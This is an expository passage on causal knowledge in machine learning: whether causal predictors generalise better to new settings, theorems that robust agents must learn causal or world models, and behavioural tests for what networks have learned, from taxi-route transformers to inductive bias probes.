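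In practice, we may not know which relationships are stable. Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, is designed to find them by training on several settings and favouring features for which the same final formula is best in each. It can detect that a relationship is unstable only if the relationship changes between those settings. If two training populations in the skin cancer example differ only in X₁, the link between X₃ and Y looks as stable as any other. Kostin and colleagues report that invariant risk minimisation then produces the same formula as ordinary training, with the same unlimited error.

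Its gains can be small even when a misleading cue is easy to identify. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested it on handwritten digits whose colour became misleading. With 2,000 training examples, it scored 91%, compared with 90% for ordinary training and 93% for a model given the digits in grey.

### Causes against everything

The invariance claim is a theorem about models whose assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether it helps with ordinary records about people. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and held one setting out of training in each. For example, they trained models to predict income in other parts of the United States and tested them on New England, and they tested models that predicted unemployment on people without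 a high school diploma.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the cues for each task using published research and, for the intensive-care tasks, the help of a medical practitioner. They called a cue "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the cue. A wider "arguably causal" group also included cues that might affect the target, and cues that both affect it and are affected by it. In the diabetes task, they classed former smoking as causal, but obesity as only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also increase weight. They put high blood pressure in neither group because they treated it as an effect of diabetes.

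In one study, researchers trained about 42,000 models and compared the best ones for each group of cues. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every cue were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the original and the new setting. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal cues did little more than guess the more common answer.

The size of the gap varied a lot. For diabetes, the accuracies in the new setting all lay within roughly one percentage point of each other, while for income they spread over about 20 points. Reddy and colleagues later repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets. Their averages for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, give an idea of a typical gap:

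| Cues | Original setting | New setting | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Nearly all of the seven-point advantage in the new setting came from the arguably causal cues. The cues that Nastl and Hardt thought unlikely to be causes added only 0.3 points, and with an ordinary neural network they lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. These averages are therefore strong evidence against using only the few cues that are certain to be causes, but much weaker evidence against using every plausible cause.

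Some of Nastl and Hardt's other results are harder to reconcile with the advice to use only causes. They could identify effects of the target in five tasks, and in all five, adding these effects to the causal cues raised accuracy in the new setting. When the task was to predict whether pupils would answer a question correctly, models did better at new schools without the cue that recorded which skill the question tested, even though that cue is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

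On the eight tasks with enough training settings, invariant risk minimisation and similar specialised methods never outperformed standard models that used the arguably causal cues.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If a new setting contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the recorded cues are enough to tell the kinds apart, then the best answer for each kind stays the same. A model that has learned those answers will transfer well, regardless of which variables cause which. They claim that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

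### Stable effects and unstable causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looking at three tasks with especially large gaps: income, public health insurance and voting. They compared how much each cue's relationship with the target had changed between settings. The relationships that had changed the most included those of many cues labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while those of many other cues had hardly changed. Under those conditions, the model with every cue should perform best.

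Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some of the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables also had an effect. The theory could then still be right, but this gives little help to a forecaster, who has to choose cues before the new setting arrives. The advice to use causes is hard to follow if experts who can consult the research literature can't identify the stable ones. Counting a cue as a cause only after its relationship had proved stable would also be circular.

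They also ran a simulation with one "causal" cue x and several others, r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

The model with all the cues was more accurate when s stayed at its training value of 1, and the model with only x was more accurate when s became −1. If this equation describes a mechanism, r is also a cause of y, so the simulation compares stable and unstable cues rather than causes and non-causes. If x and r are unrelated, keeping r adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², and dropping r adds one proportional to s². Keeping r is therefore better as long as s stays above 1/2, which is half its training strength. The simulation tested a much larger change, a complete reversal.

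Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute the success of extra cues to hidden variables that differ between settings. In one simulation, Y rose with X within every setting, but a hidden variable made Y lower in the settings where X was higher. A model trained on the pooled records learned that Y falls as X rises, and methods such as invariant risk minimisation made a similar error. When the model also received summary statistics of X for each setting, such as its average, it learned the correct direction. Adding a cue that depended on the hidden variable improved the forecasts further, even though this cue had no effect on Y.

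In the epidemic, for example, the uncorrected forecast based on two signs of infection is 0.62, while the true value is 0.80. With a third equally good sign the forecast would be 0.67, and with ten signs it would be 0.76, because a forecast based on more signs depends less on outdated assumptions about average severity. None of these signs causes sick leave, but each makes the forecast more accurate on the old records and less sensitive to the epidemic.

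It is less clear how far this explains the real datasets. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden variables from several kinds of shift occurring together, but several unrelated changes would look the same. Some of their measurements are also doubtful. In seven of the eight datasets, they estimate that the setting provides about 2 units of information about the outcome beyond what the cues provide, but the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit. Their poor results for invariant risk minimisation (64.9% in new settings) are averages over randomly chosen training options, so careful tuning might improve them.

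Another possibility is that the misleading correlations in the benchmarks change too little to do damage. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains why, on many benchmarks, models that do better in the original setting also do better in the new one. That shouldn't happen if their extra accuracy came from shortcuts that fail in the new setting.

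An average can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for examples on which the pattern breaks down, and found coherent groups of them. Any search for failures will find some, so it matters more that the groups are coherent than that they exist. A model that improves on average but gets worse for one recognisable group of patients may not be an improvement for a hospital.

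### When causal knowledge pays

Causal knowledge can improve a forecast only when the relationship between the target and a cue the model relies on changes substantially, while the mechanism that produces the target stays the same. Moving from one American region to another seldom changes many of these relationships at once. Such changes happen more often when someone acts on a cue, changes how people record it, or uses the forecast to decide on treatment.

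Nastl and Hardt describe a medical case of this last kind. Researchers in the 1990s trained models on hospital records to find pneumonia patients at low risk of death, who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care, where they survived more often. Sending them home based on the forecast would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. To foresee this, the hospital needed a graph showing the path from asthma to intensive care to survival, so it could see that its decision would remove the intensive care step. A list of causes would not have been enough, since asthma did affect survival through the care it led to.

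In their other case, models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 lost much of their accuracy when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. They lost much less if experts had first grouped the raw entries by the bodily quantity they measured. The quantities stayed the same when the entries changed, just as severity stays the same when the clinic replaces the questionnaire.

A forecaster who doesn't know which relationships have changed can check candidate models against a few outcomes from the new setting. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, choosing reliably between two candidates whose errors differ by Δ takes a number of new examples proportional to 1/Δ, on top of a minimum that grows with the number of cues. After a large shift, the all-cues formula may be so much worse than a causal one that a small sample is enough to reject it. The sample may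 be too small to separate them after a slight shift, but then choosing the wrong one adds little error.

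## Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

Nastl and Hardt's models did well in new settings without separating causes from other cues, possibly because few of the relationships they relied on changed much. Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that face far more changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, regardless of its design or training.

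An agent here is anything that makes a decision and gets a score for it, so a classifier counts as well as a robot. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average score. The proof has three premises:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. A forecast of sick leave meets this condition, but a prescription does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment.
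- The agent has low regret under every local intervention and every mixture of local interventions.

A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. For example, it might set inflammation to −2, raise it by 1, or turn every "yes" into a "no". In a mixture, chance decides which intervention takes place. Richens and Everitt chose these interventions because describing them doesn't require knowing the causal graph.

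The conclusion covers every variable that affects the score, directly or indirectly. Someone who knows the scoring rule can work out the causal graph of these variables, and its probabilities, from the agent's decisions alone. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as an environment in which some variable changes the spread of the scores but never their average, and so never changes the best decision.

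### The point where the agent switches

Suppose an employer uses an agent to decide whether to book a stand-in for each patient. The theorem covers variables with a limited number of values, so let inflammation (A) be either high or normal, and let Y be whether the patient is off work. Booking scores +1 if the patient is off work and −1 if the patient comes in. Not booking scores 0. The agent's only information about each patient is which interventions may have taken place.

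In the old records, 40% of patients have high inflammation. Of these, 70% take leave, compared with 20% of the others, so 40% of all patients take leave. A drug now brings everyone's inflammation down to normal. If the first doctor is right that inflammation causes sick leave, 20% of patients will take leave. If the second doctor is right about the hidden infection, the figure will stay at 40%.

In both cases, most treated patients come to work, so a good agent doesn't book a stand-in. We can't tell from its decision which doctor is right.

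The mixture makes the difference visible. Suppose a patient receives the drug with probability q, and otherwise a quarantine order keeps the patient at home. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If g is the average score from booking after the drug, the average score from booking under the mixture is

q × g + (1 − q) × 1

The agent should book when q is small, because the patient is probably in quarantine, but not when q is close to 1. The agent switches where the average score is 0, at q = 1/(1 − g).

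| Who is right | Off work after the drug | Average score from booking (g) | Agent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 20% | −0.6 | q = 0.625 |
| Second doctor | 40% | −0.2 | q = 0.833 |

A researcher who doesn't know the effect of the drug can run this calculation backwards. The researcher tries many values of q and finds that the agent switches at q = 0.625. Then g = 1 − 1/0.625 = −0.6. Since g is the share of patients off work minus the share at work, 20% of treated patients must be off work.

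The researcher next repeats the search with an intervention that makes everyone's inflammation high. In the first doctor's world, the result is 70%. Setting inflammation to different values changes sick leave, so inflammation must be a cause of sick leave.

With these two figures, the researcher can also work out how common high inflammation is. When nobody intervenes, booking scores −0.2 on average. This is a weighted average of 0.4 (the score when inflammation is high) and −0.6 (the score when it is normal), so 40% of patients must have high inflammation. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the score to its direct causes, then to their causes, and so on.

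The agent in this example never observed anyone's inflammation, and the researcher observed only the agent's bookings. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that one decision reveals so much, including causal relationships between variables the agent can't observe.

In the second doctor's world, both interventions on inflammation would give 40%. Inflammation would not affect the score, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about it, but interventions on the infection would reveal the effect of severity. If the agent could see each patient's inflammation, inflammation would affect the score through the agent's decision, and the theorem would cover it too.

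### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is perfect, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version for agents with some regret, meaning they fall short of the best possible score. Suppose the scheduling agent's regret can be up to 0.1. In the first doctor's world, it could then switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the researcher would infer that between 11% and 27% of treated patients are off work. In the second doctor's world, the range is 33% to 45%. These ranges don't overlap, so the researcher can still tell from the agent's bookings which doctor is right. This is no longer possible once the allowed regret exceeds about 0.14.

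When the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack some weak ones, because an agent can ignore a weak cause without losing much. According to the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, this small-regret version needs further assumptions and recovers only some of the upstream variables.

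Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, an arrow between them in a random direction and a random scoring rule. The simulated agent chose the better of two decisions, or picked at random if the worse one was within the allowed regret. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference between the two decisions' average scores before the shift, the method found the arrow's direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

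The result is encouraging for the recovery method, but the simulation involved no learning. Richens and Everitt calculated the agent's decisions from the true environment, so the decisions already contained the right information. The simulation did not test whether a trained network would make decisions this good under so many interventions.

### What the agent knows about the change

The agent in the proof receives a description of each intervention, so it has to respond well to the drug but doesn't have to discover that the drug was given. This seems to remove much of the difficulty of coping with change.

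Richens and Everitt reply that this makes their result stronger. An agent that copes without the description could also cope with it, by ignoring it. So if an agent needs causal knowledge when it knows what has changed, it needs at least as much when it doesn't know.

The reply is sound, but an agent with causal knowledge may still fail after a change it can't detect, just as the forecaster who didn't know about the drug could go wrong however well they understood sick leave. Failure after an unannounced change is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a causal model.

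An agent that receives no description of the change has to infer it from what it observes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way to do this. The agent tracks probabilities for both the current state of the world and the change that may have occurred, and uses them together to plan. The method starts from a causal model, so it is not evidence that an agent needs one.

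The premise that the best decision depends on the environment is easier to defend. Richens and Everitt use it to exclude cases where an agent can do well without a model. For example, if stand-ins were free and booking one never lost points, an agent could get a perfect score by always booking one, without learning anything about sick leave. The proof of the good regulator theorem of 1970 allows such cases, because it permits a controller that does the same thing in every state, which hardly counts as a model. The theorem is nevertheless often summarised as proving that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

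The theorem also leaves open how an agent could acquire its causal model. Suppose illness causes symptoms and an agent learns to predict illness from a large set of records. As the causal hierarchy theorem would suggest, the records don't show whether illness causes symptoms or symptoms cause illness without further assumptions. No training method can then guarantee low regret under every intervention on illness and symptoms, because the causal direction could be recovered from the resulting agent even though its data did not determine it. As with the two clinics, symptoms from a second population could determine the direction if the agent knew that someone had changed the illness rate there.

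Training in many settings therefore rewards an agent for having a causal model, but the agent may still fail to learn one. Richens and Everitt make the same point about training with a simple reward.

### Too many interventions to test

A tester could not come close to confirming the premise that the agent copes with every local intervention. Suppose 20 yes-or-no quantities all affect the score directly. To learn how one of them behaves, the procedure in the proof sets the other 19 to each of their 524,288 combinations. Covering all 20 takes more than 10 million settings, with a search for a switching point in each. Many of these settings would also be impossible outside a simulation, such as giving a patient a severe infection but no inflammation.

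Richens and Everitt list the size of this set as a limitation. They expect that an agent that handles fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal graph. This is plausible. In the scheduling example, interventions on inflammation and sick leave are enough to find the effect of one on the other, even if nobody intervenes on pain. But the theorem doesn't establish how much of the graph a given smaller set would reveal.

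### Recoverable or represented

Richens and Everitt conclude that the agent "must have learned" a causal model. More exactly, they say that its policy, the rule that turns its inputs into decisions, is "informationally equivalent" to one. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* similarly says that one can reconstruct an "implicit" model by asking the agent the right questions.

These claims are weaker than saying that the agent contains a causal graph and consults it. The scheduling agent could store a list of switching points and compare q with the relevant entry. It would book only when q is below 0.625, without calculating that 20% of treated patients take leave. The researcher does that calculation using a scoring rule that the agent need not store. Similarly, a complete table of distances between towns contains no map, but someone could use it to draw one.

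A causal model is recoverable from an agent if the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct it. The agent represents the model if parts of its internal calculation correspond to the model's variables and mechanisms, and it uses those parts to reach its decisions. The theorem proves only that the model is recoverable.

This difference can affect how the agent adapts to a new scoring rule. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that anyone with the full causal model can find the best decision after any change to the mechanisms, and for any other scoring rule that depends on the same variables. Suppose the employer now deducts two points instead of one for an idle stand-in. An agent that represents the probability of sick leave can keep that probability and recalculate the best decision, but an agent with a list of switching points needs a new list, even though the old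 one contains all the necessary information.

A complete list would be so large that a compact causal model seems more likely, as with the clinic's lookup table, but this argument is not part of the proof. A network could also be compact in other ways, such as by representing causes properly in one part of the environment and memorising decisions in another.

### Agents whose actions change the world

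Most agents that people worry about affect their environments. Richens and Everitt expected their theorem to extend to such agents, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that it does. "Mediation" means that the agent's action affects its score through the environment, as when a factory robot moves the objects it works on. The recovered model is still causal because the agent must still handle changes to the environment's mechanisms.

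*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also studies an agent that acts on its environment, but here the agent receives many different goals while the environment's mechanisms stay the same. The agent sees the complete state of the environment at every step. The paper defines a world model as the set of probabilities P(next state | current state, action).

The goals can be long sequences of steps, and some let the agent choose between two sequences. Suppose a treatment relieves a patient's pain by the next day with probability 0.3. A researcher asks the agent to give the treatment on 100 occasions when the patient is in pain, and to commit beforehand to either at most k successes or more than k. A good agent commits to "more than k" when k is well below 30 and to "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which it switches, divided by 100, is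 an estimate of the probability.

Longer goals reveal the probabilities more precisely. Let n be the greatest number of steps in a goal, and let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that does half as well as possible. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate world model if its goals are long enough. Very rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to their probability.

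The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can make perfect decisions for all such goals even though those decisions put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be.

This exemption is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the scheduling agent made a single decision with immediate results, because the two theorems use different ways to measure an unknown probability. In the earlier theorem, the researcher measures it against mixtures of interventions. Nobody intervenes on the environment in the 2025 theorem, so the researcher has to use the count of successes over a long goal instead.

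Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for better agents.

The model recovered from these agents is causal only in a limited way. It predicts how the agent's own actions affect the next state, but doesn't show how parts of the same state affect each other. Suppose an agent sees each patient's inflammation and pain every day and can give a drug. Its model may correctly predict that both will be low the day after the drug. This doesn't show whether lower inflammation reduced the pain or the drug acted on each separately. The agent doesn't need to know this for any goal it can pursue with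 that drug, but it would need to know to predict how a new drug that acted only on inflammation would affect pain.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in an unchanged one. They also state that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, but does not prove that the agent uses that model to plan.

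### Average performance and hidden states

Both theorems by Richens and his colleagues assume that the agent does well in every case, and the 2025 one also assumes that it sees the whole environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakened these assumptions. His "selection theorems" are proofs that good performance requires some kind of internal structure. They cover agents that do well only on average, choose partly at random and see only part of the environment.

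Nayebi turns each prediction into a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the agent takes the other side with probability w. The agent's chance of winning is 0.75 − 0.5w, which falls short of the best possible chance, 0.75, by a fraction of about 0.67w. If this shortfall averages 5% over many such bets, the agent takes the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time. For environments the agent sees completely, this argument recovers roughly the same world model as before. It also helps explain why the method of Richens and colleagues worked on agents that failed some goals completely.

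The recovered probabilities count as causal only if the agent's choice of an action amounts to setting it from outside, which Nayebi states as an extra assumption. Even then, they don't determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different action. Suppose half of patients get well with a treatment and half get well without it. These probabilities would be the same whether the treatment does nothing or cures exactly those who would otherwise stay ill and keeps the rest from getting well. An untreated patient who got well would also have got well with the treatment in the first case, but not in the second.

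When part of the environment is hidden, an agent's decisions may not reveal the underlying probabilities. For example, an agent that always bets on the likelier side makes the same bet whether that side has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi's solution, which resembles the mixture of the drug and quarantine, is to have the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, which the researcher varies. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

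A further theorem concerns memory. Suppose two patients both have low inflammation today. One took the drug and has a severe infection, with a 90% chance of being off work next week. The other took nothing and has a mild infection, with a 10% chance. An agent that remembers only today's reading must make the same bet on whether each patient will be off work, so it wins half the time on average. An agent that also remembered who took the drug could win 90% of the time. To perform well, the agent must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two patients.

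If the same bet has opposite correct answers before and after a change, an agent that receives no description of the change can do well in both conditions only if its memory distinguishes them.

The memory result is closer to a claim about latent factors than to one about causal graphs. An agent could distinguish the patients by estimating the severity of each infection, by storing predictions of future observations without any variable for severity, or by remembering the whole history. Under Nayebi's theorem, the agent must remember the difference between the patients, but it could do so in any of these ways.

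| Result | What the agent must do well | What its decisions reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | One decision under every local intervention | Causal graph and probabilities upstream of the score |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Adapt to changes in an environment that it also affects | Causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Many long goals in one environment that it sees completely | Effects of its own actions, but not causes within a single state |
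| Nayebi | Bets on the results of actions, on average | The same if it sees everything; otherwise, predictions of what it will observe |

### What a limited test can establish

Nayebi emphasises that an agent needs only the distinctions that its tasks test. This helps us judge what we can conclude from a few tests of a real system.

If an agent knows exactly what changed and still decides badly, the causal model recoverable from its behaviour has a gap, because a causal model is enough to calculate the best decision. The network may still represent what is missing. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may know more about its environment than its decisions reveal, for example because it makes mistakes in planning.

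Passing a test may be weak evidence of what an agent has learned. When everyone takes the drug, the scheduling agent is right not to book in either doctor's world, so passing provides no such evidence. A mixture with q = 0.7 is a much better test. Booking then scores −0.12 on average if the first doctor is right and +0.16 if the second is, so a good agent would make different decisions in the two worlds.

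Even many successes can't confirm that an agent copes with every intervention, because it might fail on the next one. A tester can, however, use a random sample to estimate average performance, which is all Nayebi's theorems require. If an agent passes all 20 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it passes all 300, the limit is 1%. These limits apply only to the kinds of change the tester sampled. For example, an agent that passes 300 tests in different regions might still fail when a doctor prescribes a new drug.

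## Telling them apart from behaviour

To tell which relationship a model uses, a tester has to choose inputs for which a direct correlation, a causal graph and a latent factor would lead to different outputs. Testing on a random sample of inputs only gives an estimate of how often the model fails. The five tests below use chosen inputs and don't require access to the network's activations. Four need only inputs and outputs, and the fifth also requires training the model a little further.

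### Changing one cue

The simplest test is to change one cue, hold the rest fixed and measure how far the forecast moves. For example, the clinic could take a patient with average inflammation and pain, whose forecast is 0, and lower the inflammation reading to −2. This change alone does little to distinguish the three accounts, because they all use the formula 0.39A + 0.39B. Their forecasts differ only when the record also includes a reason for the change.

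| Record | Direct correlation | Causal graph | Latent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = −2, B = 0, no reason given | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| A = −2 because of the drug, B = 0 | −0.78 | −0.78 | 0 |
| B = −2 because of a painkiller, A not recorded | −1.28 | −0.78 | 0 |

The last row distinguishes all three accounts. When inflammation is missing, the direct rule for pain alone is 0.64B, while the other two accounts treat the painkiller as an intervention.

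If the forecast changes, it depends on that cue, at least for records like this one. If the forecast still drops by 0.78 when the record mentions a drug whose effect the network has learned, the network is not treating inflammation as a sign of infection.

A forecast that doesn't move is harder to interpret, because the network may be discounting the reading because of the drug, or it may never use inflammation. The clinic should first check that the forecast moves when no drug is mentioned. A network might also use inflammation only for some patients. For example, if it predicts long leave whenever pain or inflammation is high, changing the inflammation reading for someone in severe pain will have no effect. A lookup table with separate rows for treated patients would also pass this test without containing any estimate of severity.

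### Two cues that always agreed

Suppose a nurse put a red sticker on the file of every patient with a high inflammation reading. The sticker and the reading agree throughout the old records, so a network could have learned to forecast from either. The clinic can test which one it uses by putting a red sticker on a file with a low reading.

A network that has learned either doctor's account should ignore the sticker, which has no effect on sick leave and adds no information once the reading is known. If the sticker raises the forecast, the network is using it as a direct cue. If the forecast doesn't change, the network isn't using the sticker, but it could still be treating the reading as a direct cue, a cause of sick leave or a sign of infection.

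For language models, the two "cues" can be two rules that fit the same training examples. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, asks which policy a model tends to learn when several achieve similar training error. Researchers have recently tested this on Qwen language models, mostly a version with 235 billion parameters. In one experiment, every training prompt told the model to answer in the language given by a tag, and the tag was always English. "Follow the tag" and "always answer in English" therefore fitted every example equally well.

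The model initially followed the language tag. The researchers then trained it on English answers written by another model. When they changed the tag to Spanish after this training, the model still tended to answer in English.

When the training tags varied among English, French and German, the model still obeyed a Spanish tag afterwards. Always using one language no longer fitted the examples, although the stranger rule of following every tag except Spanish did. Varying the tags among English, British English and Scottish English did not preserve the model's obedience to the Spanish tag.

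Other results are harder to explain. A model trained with Spanish tags still obeyed an English one. Training with requests to mention elephants didn't stop a model from mentioning cats when asked, but training with requests to mention plants interfered with later requests to mention animals.

One possible explanation is that training removes whatever it doesn't need. In the formula

output = b + cF

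suppose the flag F is 0 in every training example. The weight c then has no effect on the error, so any penalty on large weights will shrink it towards 0, and the output will no longer respond when F becomes 1. The researchers point out a gap in this explanation: it doesn't say why following the tag should fade faster than the model's other unused abilities. They suspect that no short theory covers all their results.

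Another possibility is that training on a different model's answers weakens instruction-following in general. To check this, the researchers repeated their analysis with a stricter standard, counting only models that kept at least 90% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and their main findings held. The effect also appeared, though less often, when a model trained on its own answers.

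When two rules predict different answers to a prompt, the model's answer shows which rule it follows for that prompt. Changing the subject from elephants to plants can reverse the result, so a single prompt is weak evidence about the model's general rule. A tester needs many pairs of cues and several wordings of each.

### Supplying the supposed cause

A third test uses screening off. The clinic can add severity to the record, change the inflammation reading and see whether the forecast changes. If the model uses the latent factor, the forecast stays at 0.8Z. If it uses the first doctor's graph, the forecast changes by 0.39 per unit of inflammation. The forecast changes by the same amount if the network predicts sick leave directly from the two readings.

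The network has to be able to use the new entry, which usually means it was trained on some records that include severity. But if the infection is real, an ordinary formula fitted to those records would also come out as 0.8Z, with no weight on the symptoms. A network could therefore pass by using only a direct correlation between severity and sick leave. Passing is better evidence if no training record contained both severity and sick leave, because the network would then have to combine what it learned about severity and symptoms with what it learned about symptoms and sick leave.

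Even then, we don't know which way the arrows point. This was also true of Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers, whose predictions showed the same screening off.

A model that uses the factor can also fail the test. If severity is measured by a laboratory test whose random error has a variance of 0.25, the symptoms still add some information about the true severity. The best forecast then rises by 0.21 for each unit of inflammation, so a tester who expected no change in the forecast would wrongly reject the factor account.

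### Different routes to the same situation

Two patients can have different symptoms but the same estimated severity. The estimate is 0.98 both for a patient with A = 2 and B = 0 and for one with A = 1 and B = 1. A network that uses the factor should give these patients the same forecasts for sick leave, return visits and the effect of any treatment.

In the first doctor's graph, the two patients have the same expected sick leave, 0.78, but a drug that brings inflammation to 0 would cut the first patient's leave by 1.28 and the second's by 0.64. Forecasts of the drug's effect would therefore distinguish the two accounts. A network with a separate direct rule for each outcome might treat the patients alike for one outcome and differently for another.

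Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied this idea to taxi routes in Manhattan. They trained transformers on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and then each turn. If two sequences with the same destination lead to the same intersection, the same continuations are possible from there, so a network that tracks the taxi's position should allow the same continuations after both.

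Checking only the next turn would be a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board.

They counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each turn in it a probability above 1%. They also tested whether the network could tell different situations apart. For this, they took the continuations that were possible in only one of the situations and counted how many the network allowed in only that situation. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

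| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same situation treated alike | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random routes | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The network in the top row gave valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but replacing 1% of its turns reduced this to 69%. Its valid routes evidently depended on staying close to the kind it had trained on.

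The network trained on random routes treated identical situations differently half the time, yet 97% of its routes were valid even when half its turns were replaced. The test is strict, because a pair of histories leading to the same situation fails if a single continuation has a probability just above 1% after one history and just below 1% after the other. Failure shows that something besides the current situation affects the output, but not that the effect matters in use.

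When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from this network's routes, the map contained physically impossible streets and flyovers. Occasional slips alone don't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

### Retraining on a few examples

A model's response to a new task can also show what it learned from the old one. Suppose the clinic wants its network to pick out patients who need an antibiotic, defined here as those with an estimated severity above 0.5. The clinic labels a few patients, all of whom happen to have average pain. The labels fit both "severity above 0.5" and "inflammation above about 1".

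After retraining on these labels, the network receives data for a patient with A = 0 and B = 1.5, whose estimated severity is 0.73. If the network already uses a severity estimate for its forecasts, it can reuse that estimate for the new task and will probably answer yes. If it learns a direct rule from the labels, it will probably answer no, because the labels don't train it to respond to pain. The first doctor's graph doesn't determine the answer, because it treats inflammation and pain as separate causes and these patients show the effect of only one.

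Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a general test called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in missing data in some ways rather than others. The tester proposes a set of states that might underlie the data, such as the possible positions on a game board. The tester then gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, trains a copy of the network on a few labelled examples, and records the copy's answers to new inputs. The process is repeated with new labels and a fresh copy.

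Two scores summarise the answers:

- Respecting states: how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer.
- Distinguishing states: how often two inputs in different states get different answers.

Both scores are necessary because a network that always answers 0 is consistent within each state but never distinguishes between states. With random labels, even a perfect learner gives two different states different answers only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

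They tried the method on two simple domains, with 100 sets of labels and 100 examples in each. In the lattice problem, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its position. In the board game Othello, the state is the whole board. Every Othello test opening used the same moves in a different order, so that a network couldn't score well just by recognising that two games contained the same moves.

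| Network | Lattice: respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer design of that kind) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks in the lower three rows had already learned to predict moves, and their top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time in both domains. For Othello, however, this earlier training did not improve the transformer's first score, and it lowered the second.

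The networks partly grouped boards by which moves were legal next. The transformer's score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. Training to predict moves doesn't directly reward telling apart boards with the same legal moves. This grouping looks like a latent factor that is coarser than the board.

Networks with low Othello scores can still have learned something useful about the board from the earlier training. When judging which player had more pieces, a transformer with that training was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without it. Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores did better on such tasks. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97 but come from only a handful of network designs, so they are suggestive at best.

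### Orbits and the law of gravity

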